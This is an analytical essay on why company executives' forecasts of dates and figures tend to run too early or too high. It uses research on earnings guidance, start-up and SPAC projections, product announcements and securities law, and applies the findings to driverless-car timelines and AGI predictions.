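In *Entrepreneurship* (2014), Dawson, de Meza and colleagues used surveys that followed the same people for years and found that employees who later became self-employed were already overestimating their future finances by more than those who never became self-employed. Their optimism grew once they worked for themselves, so optimists choosing self-employment is only part of the explanation. *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (2019), also by Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, compared people's optimism as employees with their later earnings in self-employment. After allowing for previous pay, the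 more optimistic half earned about 30% less than the others, which suggests that optimism had drawn some of them into businesses they should have avoided.

Most of these people ran ordinary small businesses, which are very different from AI laboratories. Selection may be stronger at the top of a big company. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take large risks and get either fired or promoted, while more careful managers end up in middle positions.

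### Telling the causes apart

An executive's sincerity alone isn't enough to judge whether a date is accurate. The founders who said four years were sincere, but they were off by eight years. The executive in the cheap-talk model had a motive to exaggerate but still said "fast" only when it was true. However, the different causes of a too-early date leave different evidence.

| Cause | Private date | When more money depends on the date | Dates for rivals' products |
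|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Later than the public one | Public date gets earlier | Early only if that helps the speaker |
| Planning fallacy | Same as the public one | Little change | Later than for the speaker's own |
| Overconfidence | Same, with too narrow a range | Little change | Ranges also too narrow |
| Selection | Same as the public one | Little change for any one speaker | Early too, if the optimism is about the technology |

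Private estimates are the most direct evidence. Internal schedules or emails that gave a later date than the press release would strongly suggest exaggeration. Without these, the nearest substitute in the driverless-car case is the Bloomberg summit poll, in which executives were more cautious than their industry's announcements. This is consistent with exaggeration, but the executives polled may not have been the ones making the promises. Even a private estimate that matched the public date wouldn't fully clear the speaker. *Curb Your Enthusiasm* mentions a theory that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at persuading others, so an executive who needs investors to believe AGI will arrive in 2028 may come to believe it too.

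Executives' personal investments are also evidence of what they believe. Ben-David and colleagues note that economists have used chief executives' shareholdings to judge how confident they are. A chief executive who could sell but keeps nearly all their money in the company probably believes in it. Shareholdings are weaker evidence about a date, since an AI company could be a good investment even if AGI took fifteen years, and a founder may hold shares to keep control. A bet like Christiano's is more informative because it pays only if the date is right. Company spending falls somewhere in between. Ford probably wouldn't have put $1 billion into Argo AI if it had thought 2021 was a fantasy, but it could have invested while expecting driverless cars to arrive later.

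If an executive's dates get earlier before each sale of shares and later afterwards, exaggeration is the most likely explanation. Field studies of companies' earnings forecasts can make this comparison across many firms, but for one person it is only suggestive. Hassabis moved his AGI forecast earlier only after Isomorphic's investors had invested in May 2026. If the fundraising explained the change, we would expect the opposite order, although the company will presumably need more money.

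Forecasts about rivals can separate the planning fallacy from a more general optimism. In 2015, Ford's Mark Fields forecast fully autonomous cars within five years but didn't claim that Ford would have one by then. Because he was forecasting other companies' work, he can't have been underestimating how long Ford's would take, and he had little to gain by announcing that competitors might get there first. Optimism about the technology, which much of the industry's leadership shared, explains his forecast better than salesmanship does.

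## Evidence from earnings guidance, start-up projections and product announcements

We can estimate how much a company's need for money affects its forecasts by comparing thousands of forecasts from companies with very different needs, which one executive's record doesn't allow. Accounting researchers have the best data for this comparison. Listed companies publish guidance (forecasts of their own results), and audited accounts show within about a year how accurate it was. Start-ups forecast further ahead, their forecasts are less likely to be checked, and their errors are much larger.

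### Profit forecasts by listed companies

In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2002) collected 955 forecasts of annual profit that 600 US companies issued between 1996 and 2000. They took each company's first forecast for the year, because an early forecast leaves the most time to benefit from misleading people. They measured the error as forecast profit per share minus actual profit per share, divided by the share price. If a company with a share price of $40 forecasts $2.20 a share and earns $2.00, it has overestimated its profit by 10%, but the error is only 0.5% of the share price.

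The forecasts were too high by an average of about 1.6% of the share price, but the bias depended on who was forecasting and how easily outsiders could detect exaggeration. Rogers and Stocken scored each company on how hard its profits were to predict, using signs such as how much outside analysts disagreed and how wrong they had been before. Where profits were hard to predict, companies at risk of bankruptcy were more optimistic than healthy ones. Outsiders can't easily tell exaggeration from bad luck at these companies, so managers of struggling ones can promise a recovery with less risk of being caught.

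Companies in industries dominated by a few firms, however, were more pessimistic than companies with many competitors when their profits were hard to predict. This is probably because high profits attract new rivals, and a company with few rivals has the most to lose from another one. A leading AI company might have a similar reason to play down its prospects, but doing so would make it harder to raise money.

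Rogers and Stocken also expected companies that had been too optimistic before to be too optimistic again. They found only a weak link, which could have been due to chance. More than a third of the forecasts had no earlier one to compare with, but leaving those out didn't change the result. One missed forecast may therefore be of little use in predicting whether the next will be missed, although this doesn't apply to Musk's long series of missed dates.

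Companies now usually issue a forecast on the same day as their latest results. Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The association between current earnings surprises and the ex post bias*, studied 29,559 of these forecasts from 1,927 companies between 2001 and 2019. They compared two groups, companies that had just missed analysts' expectations and those that had beaten them by more than two cents a share, with companies that had met or only slightly beaten expectations.

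After a miss, forecasts were more optimistic by 0.38% of the share price, or about 18 cents on the average share in the sample. After a large beat, they were more pessimistic by 0.46%, or about 22 cents. Managers who have just disappointed investors want them to believe things will improve, while managers who have just done very well may want to keep next year's targets low.

An honest manager could produce the same pattern by assuming each surprise was temporary. Baginski and colleagues therefore checked whether the bias was larger where managers had more to gain or less to fear. The table shows the results as percentages of the share price, with a plus sign for more optimism and a minus sign for more pessimism.

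| Group of forecasts | After a miss | After a large beat |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.38 | −0.46 |
| Few analysts follow the company | +0.71 | −0.56 |
| Many analysts follow the company | +0.07 | −0.28 |
| Two or more quarters ahead | +0.42 | −0.53 |
| One quarter ahead | +0.29 | −0.21 |
| Low risk of lawsuits | +0.62 | −0.53 |
| High risk of lawsuits | +0.42 | −0.37 |
| Managers with most reason to worry about their careers | +0.47 | −0.60 |
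| Managers with least reason to worry | −0.03 | −0.31 |

Managers' optimism after a miss almost disappeared when many analysts followed the company or when the managers' careers were safe. That pattern is hard to explain as an honest mistake. Managers with few analysts to learn from might forecast less accurately, but that alone should produce errors in both directions. Baginski and colleagues conclude only that the bias is partly deliberate, because forecast records can't prove what managers intended.

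Analysts picked up the bias too. After a miss, their own forecasts were too optimistic by 0.30% of the share price if the company had issued a forecast, but by only 0.03% if it hadn't. Companies that issue forecasts may differ from those that don't, but analysts seem to have partly copied the managers. BDO's average date for driverless cars had the same weakness, more obviously.

The median forecast by managers in this sample was slightly too low. The average was too high by 0.22% of the share price because a minority of forecasts were much too high.

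Paying managers in share options may also make their forecasts more optimistic, because options become more valuable as the share price rises, which gives managers a reason to talk it up. In *Option Compensation and Optimism Bias in Management Earnings Forecasts*, Chi, Ziebart and Campbell (2019) found that, in US forecasts from 1998 to 2005, companies that gave their executives more options issued more optimistic forecasts. This is weak evidence, because companies that pay heavily in options may be unusual in other ways, and the paper's text describes a strong effect of forecast horizon that its table of results doesn't show.

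### Lowering expectations before the result

A company can gain from high expectations for most of the year and from low ones just before it announces its results. *The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2001) tracked analysts' profit forecasts month by month from 1983 to 1998. A year before the announcement, the average forecast was too high by 0.9% of the share price, or 27 cents on a $30 share. The forecasts then fell as the announcement approached.

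Until 1991, the median earnings forecast never fell below the actual result. It began to do so in 1992, and from 1995 to 1998 the median forecast in the last month before the announcement was about 1.5 cents too low. That trivial amount was enough for a company to say it had beaten expectations.

By then, companies were paying executives much more in options, and a 1991 rule change had let executives sell shares as soon as they exercised an option. Many companies allowed such sales only in the period just after results came out, which was when executives most wanted a high share price. The switch from optimism to pessimism was most common at companies whose executives sold shares after the announcement. Pessimism just before the results was also more common at companies that were about to issue new shares.

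Richardson and colleagues didn't observe what managers told the analysts, so they could only infer that managers were lowering expectations. But the pattern resembles Altman's behaviour in January 2025, when he was bold about AGI and modest about OpenAI's next product, although two statements by one person are weak evidence.

Companies can also adjust the result to match the forecast. Rogers and Stocken cite evidence that some managers issue a profit forecast and then use their discretion over the accounts to meet it. *Do Analysts Sacrifice Forecast Accuracy for Informativeness?* found that analysts who suspect this depart from the company's guidance to correct for it. Their forecasts are then further from the reported profit but closer to what it would have been without the adjustment.

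The analysts in that study had financial accounts to examine. An AI company could meet its own AGI date by choosing a looser definition of AGI, and outsiders would have no audited figure to check the claim against.

*Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' forecasts of annual profit with analysts'. Analysts were more accurate when a company's fortunes followed the wider economy, including growth and energy costs, while managers were more accurate when the results depended on their own actions. Musk's relative success with Tesla's release dates fits this pattern. By the same logic, the head of an AI laboratory should be better at predicting its next release than when the whole field will solve a research problem.

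### Start-ups looking for investors

Private companies seeking venture capital often make financial forecasts several years ahead. Armstrong, Dávila and colleagues (2007), in *Biases in Multi-Year Management Financial Forecasts*, studied US companies' forecasts for one to five years ahead. The table gives their main results, as reported in IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias*.

| Forecast | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Five years ahead |
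|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, all companies | 35% too high | 67% too high | 122% too high |
| Revenue, biotech | 49% too high | Not given | 305% too high |
| Revenue, retail | 41% too low | Not given | 3% too high |

Across all the companies, forecasts slightly underestimated next year's revenue but underestimated costs by more, so profit forecasts were too high. IESE Insight suggests that forecasting low costs makes a company look careful with money, while forecasting modest revenue shows why it needs more money. When forecasting five years ahead, the companies overestimated both revenue and costs, but revenue by more.

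The biotech companies forecast about four times the revenue they had five years later, while the retailers' forecasts were nearly right. This difference is the most relevant result for AI. An investor can compare a new shop's forecast with the sales of existing shops, but has much less evidence for judging a forecast from a company whose main asset is a patent or an untested drug.

Some of that gap could arise without any exaggeration. Suppose a biotech company's drug has a one-in-four chance of working and would bring in $100 million in revenue if it did. If the company forecasts $100 million, it is reporting its plan honestly, but across many such companies the forecasts will average four times the actual revenue. An AI executive may likewise give the date when AGI will arrive if the company's current methods keep working, so a listener also needs to know how likely that is.

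If a company's revenue forecast for year five is four times too high, the delay depends on how fast its revenue grows and need not be fourfold. At 50% growth a year, the company will reach the forecast level about three and a half years late, a slip ratio of 1.7. At 20%, it will be more than seven years late, a ratio of 2.5. These ratios are close to those of the driverless-car companies, although a biotech company whose drug fails may never reach its forecast.

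Start-ups continue to overestimate their revenue after first raising money. Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues (2021) used annual revenue forecasts from companies backed by two large venture capital firms in Europe. On average, the companies overestimated the next year's revenue by 22%, according to Vlerick Business School's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders*. Founders overestimated by 15%, and chief executives who hadn't founded the company by 27%.

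If companies were too optimistic mainly because optimists start them, founders should have overestimated by more than hired chief executives, who may feel more pressure to impress investors. But founders could still be more optimistic about a technology's distant future, since this study only tested forecasts of next year's sales.

### Companies that listed through SPACs

A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a listed company that holds its investors' cash but has no business of its own. It merges with a private company, which then becomes listed without an ordinary share offering. Several companies in the driverless-car industry took this route in 2020 and 2021, including Aurora, Velodyne and Luminar. Aurora develops driverless lorries, while Velodyne and Luminar made lidar, the laser sensors that many driverless cars use.

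Companies with bold forecasts had a legal advantage in SPAC mergers because, as Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023) explain in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, these mergers could use the safe-harbor rules on forecasts and ordinary share offerings couldn't. The people who set up the SPACs also had a reason to be optimistic. In *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?*, Dambra, Even-Tov and George (2021) counted 142 mergers between 2010 and 2020, more than 90% of which came with a forecast.

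*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* covers SPAC mergers from 2004 to 2021, in which companies typically forecast about four years ahead. Only 35% of the companies whose later revenue was available met or beat their revenue forecasts. The companies forecast about three times the growth that comparable companies achieved. The 35% figure excludes companies that collapsed before reporting any revenue, so the true success rate may be lower.

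Forecasts quickly became less accurate as the horizon lengthened. Companies met 42% of their one-year forecasts but only 21% of their two-year ones, according to the study's online appendix. The median one-year error was about zero, but the average was a shortfall equal to 13% of the company's assets, so a few companies must have missed very badly. Forecasts for the year already under way were more accurate. SPACInsider (2021), a trade site with an interest in defending SPACs, found that companies that announced mergers in 2020 missed their revenue forecasts for that year by a median of about 8%.

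After they merged, the companies tended to issue fewer forecasts and to cover shorter periods, according to University of Michigan News' *U-M research tempers optimistic projections for special purpose acquisition companies, or SPACs*. This fits the idea that they had made the long forecasts to sell the merger. But they also had to report results regularly after merging, which might have made them more cautious even if their earlier forecasts were sincere.

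### Release dates for products

Product release dates resemble AGI dates more than profit forecasts do, because both mainly predict when something will exist. Software companies have missed release dates for so long that the industry has a word, vaporware, for products that companies announce years before delivering them, if they ever do. In 2001 the marketing researchers Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao argued that companies may do this on purpose, because an early announcement can discourage rivals from developing a similar product. They found evidence from the software industry consistent with this.

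Early product announcements and pessimistic profit forecasts can therefore both serve to deter rivals. A rival may stay out of a market because it looks unprofitable, or because another company seems certain to get there first. An early AGI date could discourage competitors for the second reason, though it might just as easily persuade them to hurry.

Crowdfunded products are often late even when their founders mostly mean to deliver. In 2014 the management scholar Ethan Mollick reported that most founders of successfully funded Kickstarter projects seemed to meet their obligations to backers, but more than three-quarters delivered late. Projects that raised more money tended to have longer delays. The extra money probably made the projects bigger and harder to finish. It can't have led founders to promise earlier delivery, because they set their dates before they knew how much they would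 raise.

### Whether investors already allow for the bias

Companies gain little from biased forecasts if investors correct for the bias, and Rogers and Stocken found that investors partly do. When a company forecast higher profits than analysts expected, its share price rose less if its circumstances suggested that it was exaggerating. The price did not appear to correct further over the next 30 trading days, so investors seem to have immediately allowed for about the right amount of exaggeration.

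Investors were less careful with bad news. When a company forecast lower profits than analysts expected, investors at first accepted the figure, even though these forecasts were just as over-optimistic as the others. Over the following weeks, share prices fell further at the companies most likely to have understated their problems. People may make the same mistake when a company postpones a product, because admitting a delay sounds frank. The new date can also be too early, as it was for Musk's coast-to-coast drive.

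In the later sample of forecasts issued alongside results, Baginski and colleagues found that investors corrected for the bias over about 60 trading days, with no immediate correction on average. Investors were quicker when the managers had a history of biased forecasts and, on weaker evidence, when professional investors owned more of the company.

Small investors did worst with SPACs. When companies forecast faster growth in their merger announcements, the share price rose more and small investors traded more, but Dambra and colleagues found little evidence that professional investors responded. The companies with the most extreme forecasts then fell well short of both their forecasts and their peers, according to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Investors lose out when investing in ‘blank-check’ SPACs*.

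Company forecasts can still be useful. Miller (2009), in *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?*, reviewed several decades of research and found that share prices consistently respond to these forecasts, and that one company's forecast can move its competitors' share prices. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2013) argue that a forecast that is always wrong by a similar amount can be more useful than a more accurate one with unpredictable errors, because investors can correct for a steady error.

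Applying the same discount to every forecast can lower the more careful ones too much. If an investor knows that start-ups overestimate next year's revenue by 22% on average, and divides every forecast by 1.22, the Vlerick figures imply that the typical founder's corrected forecast would be about 6% too low and the typical hired executive's about 4% too high.

### What makes the bias larger

The errors in company forecasts grow with the horizon. SPAC companies missed their revenue forecasts for the current year by about 8%, while the venture-backed companies overestimated profits by 35% one year ahead and 122% five years ahead. These studies measure the error in an amount forecast for a given year, whereas a slip ratio measures how late an event came, so they don't show that a long AGI forecast needs a larger slip ratio than a short one. In the driverless-car record, some of the highest ratios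 come from Musk's shortest forecasts.

How easily outsiders can check a claim seems to matter at least as much. Over the same five-year horizon, retailers' revenue forecasts were nearly right, while biotech companies' were four times too high. Among listed companies, coverage by many analysts removed most of the optimism after a bad result. AGI dates are even harder to check than a biotech company's forecasts.

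Companies that need money have a reason to inflate their forecasts, but the threat of penalties can restrain them. Rogers and Stocken left fundraising out of their analysis because earlier research by Frankel, McNichols and Wilson had found that companies about to raise money gave unbiased forecasts. Investors who lose money on new shares are likely to sue, so these companies had to be careful. SPAC companies also needed money, but they had more legal protection, and their forecasts were far too high. The two groups differed in many other ways, so the law can't explain the whole difference in their forecasts.

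In 2024 US regulators made SPACs face the same liability for forecasts as ordinary share offerings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026) describes an economic model in which most of the benefit to investors comes from stopping a few weak companies from completing mergers on the strength of their forecasts. The rule also has a drawback in the model, because forecasts help experienced investors tell good companies from bad ones. The failure of the investors' case against Tesla suggests that a chief executive who gives an AGI date in an interview probably faces less legal risk than a company selling new shares.

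The sizes of these errors shouldn't be applied to AGI forecasts. A company that forecasts next year's profit can start from last year's, and its accounts will show on a known date whether it was right. A company forecasting AGI has neither advantage. Biotech start-ups are probably the closest comparison, since they also raise money on research that might fail. But a drug has to pass trials that a regulator judges, and there is no equivalent test for AGI.

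## Checking whether an insider's forecast carries information

Nobody can score an AGI date until it arrives. But on the day an executive gives one, a listener can already look at how precise it is, what the company is doing about it and what else the company has told people. A date that the executive would have given whatever the facts carries no information. It therefore helps to look for things that would be harder to say or do if the date were wrong. These nine questions are a reasonable start:

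1. Could an outsider tell whether the forecast had come true?
2. Is the date near, and does it depend mostly on work the company already knows how to do?
3. Does the company give supporting facts that outsiders can check?
4. How accurate were the speaker's earlier forecasts?
5. Has the company committed money or signed contracts that depend on the date?
6. Would the speaker lose anything by being wrong?
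7. Do the company's private statements agree with its public ones?
8. Does the forecast go against the speaker's interest?
9. Has the date stayed put?

Accounting researchers have studied several of these, but they mostly measure how far a share price moves after a company issues a forecast. That shows whether investors believed the forecast, but they may have been wrong to believe it. To judge accuracy, we mostly have to rely on the much smaller record of driverless-car forecasts.

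### A clear test, a near date and checkable facts

A forecaster who doubts a prediction has a reason to keep it vague, so precision ought to be a good sign. Miller found agreement across studies that investors and analysts respond more strongly to more precise profit forecasts.

Honda made one of the few precise driverless forecasts that nearly came true. In 2017 it expected to have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020. Gizmodo, in an article mocking the industry's missed dates, credited Honda with launching one in March 2021, about three months late, which gives a slip ratio of less than 1.1. But the launch was limited to 100 leased cars in Japan, which could drive themselves only in slow motorway traffic.

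John Zimmer's forecast that most Lyft rides would be autonomous by 2021 was as precise as Honda's, and it failed completely. A forecast with a clear test can still be wrong, but without one nobody can score it, and the speaker can claim success whatever happens. The prospect of being checked may not restrain managers much. Van Buskirk concludes in *Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements* that managers value their control over such statements more than they fear outsiders verifying them.

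A near date gives a company less time to run into surprises. For example, when Aurora, the driverless-lorry company run by Chris Urmson, announced its SPAC merger in July 2021, it planned to launch its lorries in late 2023. It later moved the launch to the end of 2024, and in October 2024 it postponed the launch again, to April 2025. It met that date, with lorries running between Dallas and Houston. The slip ratio is about 1.5 for the 2021 plan and about 1 for the final one. A few weeks after the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat because the lorry's manufacturer, Paccar, asked it to.

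By October 2024 Aurora had a lorry that could drive the route and was mainly finishing its safety checks. Elon Musk's July 2020 forecast of basic Level 5 functionality had a similar horizon, less than six months, but Tesla still had to solve the central technical problem. So a listener should ask what has to happen before the date. A short horizon is reassuring if the remaining jobs are ones the company has done before, such as building cars or applying for permits, but much less so if one of them requires a discovery.

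The best-researched check is whether a forecast comes with supporting facts. In *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003) looked at what US managers added to their profit forecasts. They compared general remarks that nobody could check ("soft talk") with further forecasts that outsiders could verify later, such as forecasts of revenue or costs. Share prices responded to good-news forecasts only if managers had added verifiable forecasts, but they responded to bad news either way.

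Investors have good reason to care about this, because a manager who exaggerates next year's profit and also forecasts revenue and costs has to misstate at least one of those too, and so has more chances of being caught. An AI executive could take the same risk by giving an AGI date, forecasting what the company's models will be able to do in each year before it, and naming a public test for each step.

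Checkable facts can also show early that a forecast is failing. Tekedra Mawakana's target of a million weekly Waymo rides by the end of 2026 was clearly testable, and Waymo already had a working service. But California's regulator publishes Waymo's rides in the state, and Hubbard's figure for September was about 357,000 a week. That is about half of the roughly 700,000 California would need for Waymo to reach the target if the state's share of rides stayed the same.

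How late Waymo reaches a million weekly rides depends on another forecast, for the size of its fleet. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October 2026 and plans to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). It now provides 500,000 rides a week, or 125 per car, so at that rate it would need 8,000 cars to reach a million. If it adds cars at a steady pace, it will have that many in about February 2027, only a month or two later than Mawakana forecast. But if rides keep growing as they did between February and October, by about 25% in eight months, they won't reach a million until late 2028. The size of the fleet in spring 2027 should show which is more likely, although each extra car may provide fewer rides.

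### The speaker's record

According to Miller's review, Amy Hutton and Phillip Stocken's *Prior forecasting accuracy and investor reaction to management earnings forecasts* (2021) found that share prices respond more to forecasts from companies that have forecast accurately and often. Companies with a strong record can move their share price even with a forecast far from what people expected.

Investors may even discount managers' forecasts too heavily. Ng, Tuna and Verdi (2013), in *Management Forecast Credibility and Underreaction to News*, give the example of a company that investors expect to earn 5 cents a share. Its managers forecast 10 cents, but investors don't fully trust them and settle on 7. The company then earns 10, and the share price has to catch up. In US data from the mid-1990s to 2008, shares rose 3.65% more than similar shares in the three months after the fifth of forecasts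 with the best news. Prices had less catching up to do when a company's past forecasts had been accurate, so investors had discounted the less trusted companies' forecasts too heavily.

This conflicts with Rogers and Stocken's finding that investors discounted good news by about the right amount. Their sample was smaller and their window shorter, so neither result is conclusive. But the link they found between past and future optimism was weak, so a listener shouldn't assume that a company must be wrong again, at least after a single miss.

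In a forecaster's record, the steadiness of the errors may matter more than their size. In *Management Forecast Consistency* (2014), Hilary, Hsu and Wang imagine one manager whose forecasts are always three cents too low and another whose forecasts are one cent too low half the time and one cent too high the rest. The second manager is more accurate, but the first is more useful, because a listener can add three cents and get the exact answer. In 6,813 quarterly forecasts from 2002 to 2010, steadiness increased investors' response by two to five times as much as accuracy did. Professional investors rewarded steadiness, while small investors paid more attention to accuracy.

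Musk fails on both counts. The slip ratios for his forecasts of unsupervised driving range from 1.2 to 11.5, so no single correction would have fixed them. Hilary and colleagues' sample included only chief executives who had made at least six forecasts in the previous two years, all with known results. No AI executive can have a record like that for AGI, because it arrives only once.

A date that keeps moving is a warning that a listener can notice long before the event. Between October 2015 and September 2025, Musk's date for autonomy got only about three months closer for each year that passed. Aurora's planned launch got about seven months closer each year, going from about two and a half years away in July 2021 to six months away in October 2024. An honest forecaster may still have good reasons to move a date. Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that investors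 might trust a manager's later forecasts more if the manager had explained what went wrong with the earlier ones. A date that doesn't move can also be wrong. Ford kept to 2021 for more than three years and never launched the car.

### Money and contracts

A company that doubts its own date shouldn't want to spend heavily on meeting it. Managers' purchases of their own company's shares can be informative for the same reason. Gu and Li (2007), in *The Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure and Insider Stock Transactions*, studied technology companies' announcements of their innovation plans, which resemble AGI forecasts more than profit forecasts do. Share prices rose more after these announcements if managers had been buying shares beforehand. The shares those managers had bought also did better later, so the managers probably knew good news was coming.

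An executive who announces a breakthrough and then sells shares gives listeners less reason to believe it than one who buys shares before announcing it. In a study of companies' announcements about products and expansion, the accounting researcher Guanming He found that managers tended to release good news before selling their shares and bad news before buying, and that this was more common where the chief executive was powerful. Neither buying nor selling is much evidence about a date, because a breakthrough can make a company more valuable even if it comes years later than promised.

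A company's heavy spending on a technology can be weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo AI closed in 2022, and GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it gave up the robotaxi business in 2024. The spending is evidence that both companies believed their forecasts, but the forecasts were wrong. It may also have made them less careful in public, because a company that has already spent billions needs to keep its investors' confidence.

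Contracts can commit a company to less than they appear to. In 2018 Waymo arranged to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars over the next few years, but eight years later its entire fleet was a fifth of that size. The 2026 plan for 20,000 cars looks better supported, because Waymo has borrowed money to expand a service that already carries paying passengers. In 2018 nobody had yet run such a service. Spending is stronger evidence for a forecast when it buys more of something that already works than when it pays for research. By this standard, AI companies' spending on data centres is weak evidence about AGI, because they can use the same computers to serve customers of today's models.

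### Penalties and the safe harbour

US law does little to punish a bad forecast. Until 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, barred companies from including forecasts in their official filings. It argued that market forces weren't enough to make managers honest, as Rogers and Stocken recount. Investors who lost money could sue companies that did make forecasts.

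Congress made those lawsuits much harder to win in 1995 with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Its safe harbour for forward-looking statements protects listed companies in two main ways. A forecast is protected if the company attaches meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without them, investors still have to show that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. According to Knowledge at Wharton, critics called the law a "license to lie" because investors can no longer win by showing that a forecast was reckless or incompetent.

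Tesla has tested this protection in court twice. In 2017 it aimed to make 5,000 cars a week, and factory staff told Musk the goal was unreasonable. Investors sued after Tesla missed it. In January 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their case. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* explains that the safe harbour covers aspirations if the company attaches proper warnings. The staff's doubts didn't count as proof of fraud because the investors hadn't shown that Musk shared them.

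The second case concerned what Musk and Tesla told investors about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. A district judge dismissed it on 30 September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that the judge found that most of the statements were covered by the safe harbour, were puffery (optimism too vague to sue over), or were not false when Musk or Tesla made them.

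The investors appealed and lost. In the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three judges considered eight statements about when Tesla would achieve full autonomy. They treated at least four as opinions, and found that the investors hadn't given enough reason to think Musk disbelieved his own timeline. His share sales didn't persuade them, because he had sold after the bad news came out and needed cash to buy Twitter. Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned also counted in its favour. Mealey's reports that the judges refused to reconsider (*9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

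In these rulings, the courts asked whether the investors had a plausible case that Musk lied, and none found that his dates were reasonable. A sincere forecaster hasn't lied, even if he is wrong every year. A chief executive who avoids outright lies and whose lawyers add the usual warnings therefore faces almost no penalty for a bad AGI date.

Customers may have a better chance than investors. In March 2026 Tesla was asking the Ninth Circuit to stop a group of buyers from suing together under California's consumer laws (Mealey's, *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw ‘Self-Driving’ Claim*, 2026). That case is about what Tesla claimed its cars could do, so it might discourage exaggeration about an existing product without affecting dates for a future one. The safe harbour doesn't cover the documents for an initial public offering, so an AGI date in them would deserve more weight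 than the same date in an interview.

### What the company says elsewhere

A company may be more careful with a regulator than with its investors. In January 2021 Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that Teslas would drive more reliably than people by the end of the year. In letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020 and March 2021, Tesla was noncommittal about whether it could achieve full autonomy by then. It told the department that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

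The Ninth Circuit didn't think the letters proved fraud, partly because Tesla never told the regulator that the date was impossible, but someone deciding whether to believe a forecast needs less proof than a court. The letters showed that Tesla wouldn't commit to the date when writing to a regulator that could restrict its cars. They also showed that Musk had assumed progress would continue at the same rate, as GM's Dan Ammann had done openly in 2017. Reporters were writing about the first letters by March 2021, so outsiders had most of the year to compare them with Musk's public forecast.

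Sometimes an executive gives both versions in public. On 3 December 2026, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless system would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Minutes later, a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, reports that Musk admitted to being "a little bit slow" on selling the car because it has no controls. The car can drive only inside fixed areas, so an owner would be stranded anywhere else.

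If Musk were really 99% sure, the missing steering wheel should matter for only about another year. He had other reasons for caution, such as the mess passengers leave in taxis, and "work" might mean that the software is capable even where the law doesn't allow its use. But he expects Tesla to keep the vast majority of Cybercabs itself, and he said it had to be careful about expanding. Those answers concern what Tesla will sell and to whom, so they are a better guide to 2027 than the 99% figure.

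In July 2026, Musk and his executives were more cautious on a call with analysts, where caution was expensive. A year earlier, he had predicted "hyper-exponential" growth for the robotaxi service. On the call, the company discussed the details of expanding one city at a time, and a vice-president explained that regulations differed between cities. Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, only 380,000 of them without a monitor in the car. Tesla's shares fell 9.8% the next day, a loss of more than $140 billion in market value, although the company's financial results may have contributed.

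An executive has little reason to give investors bad news unless it's true. The July caution has held up well so far, since Tesla was running cars without monitors in only eight places in early December. But Rogers and Stocken found that bad news can also be too optimistic, and Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton that the academic case for trusting it more was "not well-founded".

It can also be hard to tell whether a speaker gains from good news or bad news. Miller cites evidence that companies tend to release bad news just before they grant share options to executives, who benefit if the share price is low on the day of the grant.

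Chris Urmson was raising money for Aurora when he said driverless vehicles would take 30 to 50 years to spread, but saying so probably did little to harm his interests. Aurora's investors presumably cared more about the next five years than about 2050, and he was much bolder about the near future. In one interview from that period, which a reader quoted under the 2019 post by Brooks, he expected tens of thousands of the vehicles on the road over the next five years. In October 2026 Waymo still had only about 4,000.

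Gill Pratt of Toyota was cautious about the near future too. In January 2017 he said Level 5 was a long way off but expected companies to have Level 4 cars running in specific areas within a decade. With a month of that decade left, Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all carry passengers in parts of US cities with no monitor in the car. Toyota was promising less than its rivals at the time, so doubts about Level 5 may have served its interests. In a 2017 forecast quoted by Gizmodo, the consultancy McKinsey also thought Level 4 cars would probably appear within five years, but only in chosen areas, and that proving them safe might take years. Waymo's service near Phoenix opened three years later.

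Pratt and McKinsey both said what the cars wouldn't be able to do. That seems a better sign than general modesty, because it shows the forecaster has thought about which parts of the problem are hard. But Ford also said its car would work only in limited areas.

### Trying the questions on past forecasts

The table applies three of the questions to eight forecasts. It leaves out the others because outsiders can't answer them for most of these companies.

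| Forecast | Clear test | Near date, familiar work | Large sums committed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, 2017: Level 3 car by 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | Three months late |
| Aurora, October 2024: driverless lorries by April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | On time |
| Musk, June 2025: a car delivers itself on 28 June | Yes | Yes | No | On time |
| Waymo, February 2026: a million weekly rides by the end of the year | Yes | Yes | Yes | About half in October |
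| Ford, 2016: high-volume Level 4 car in 2021 | Partly | No | Yes | Never happened |
| Ammann, GM, 2017: ready for large-scale service in 2019 | Partly | No | Yes | Never happened |
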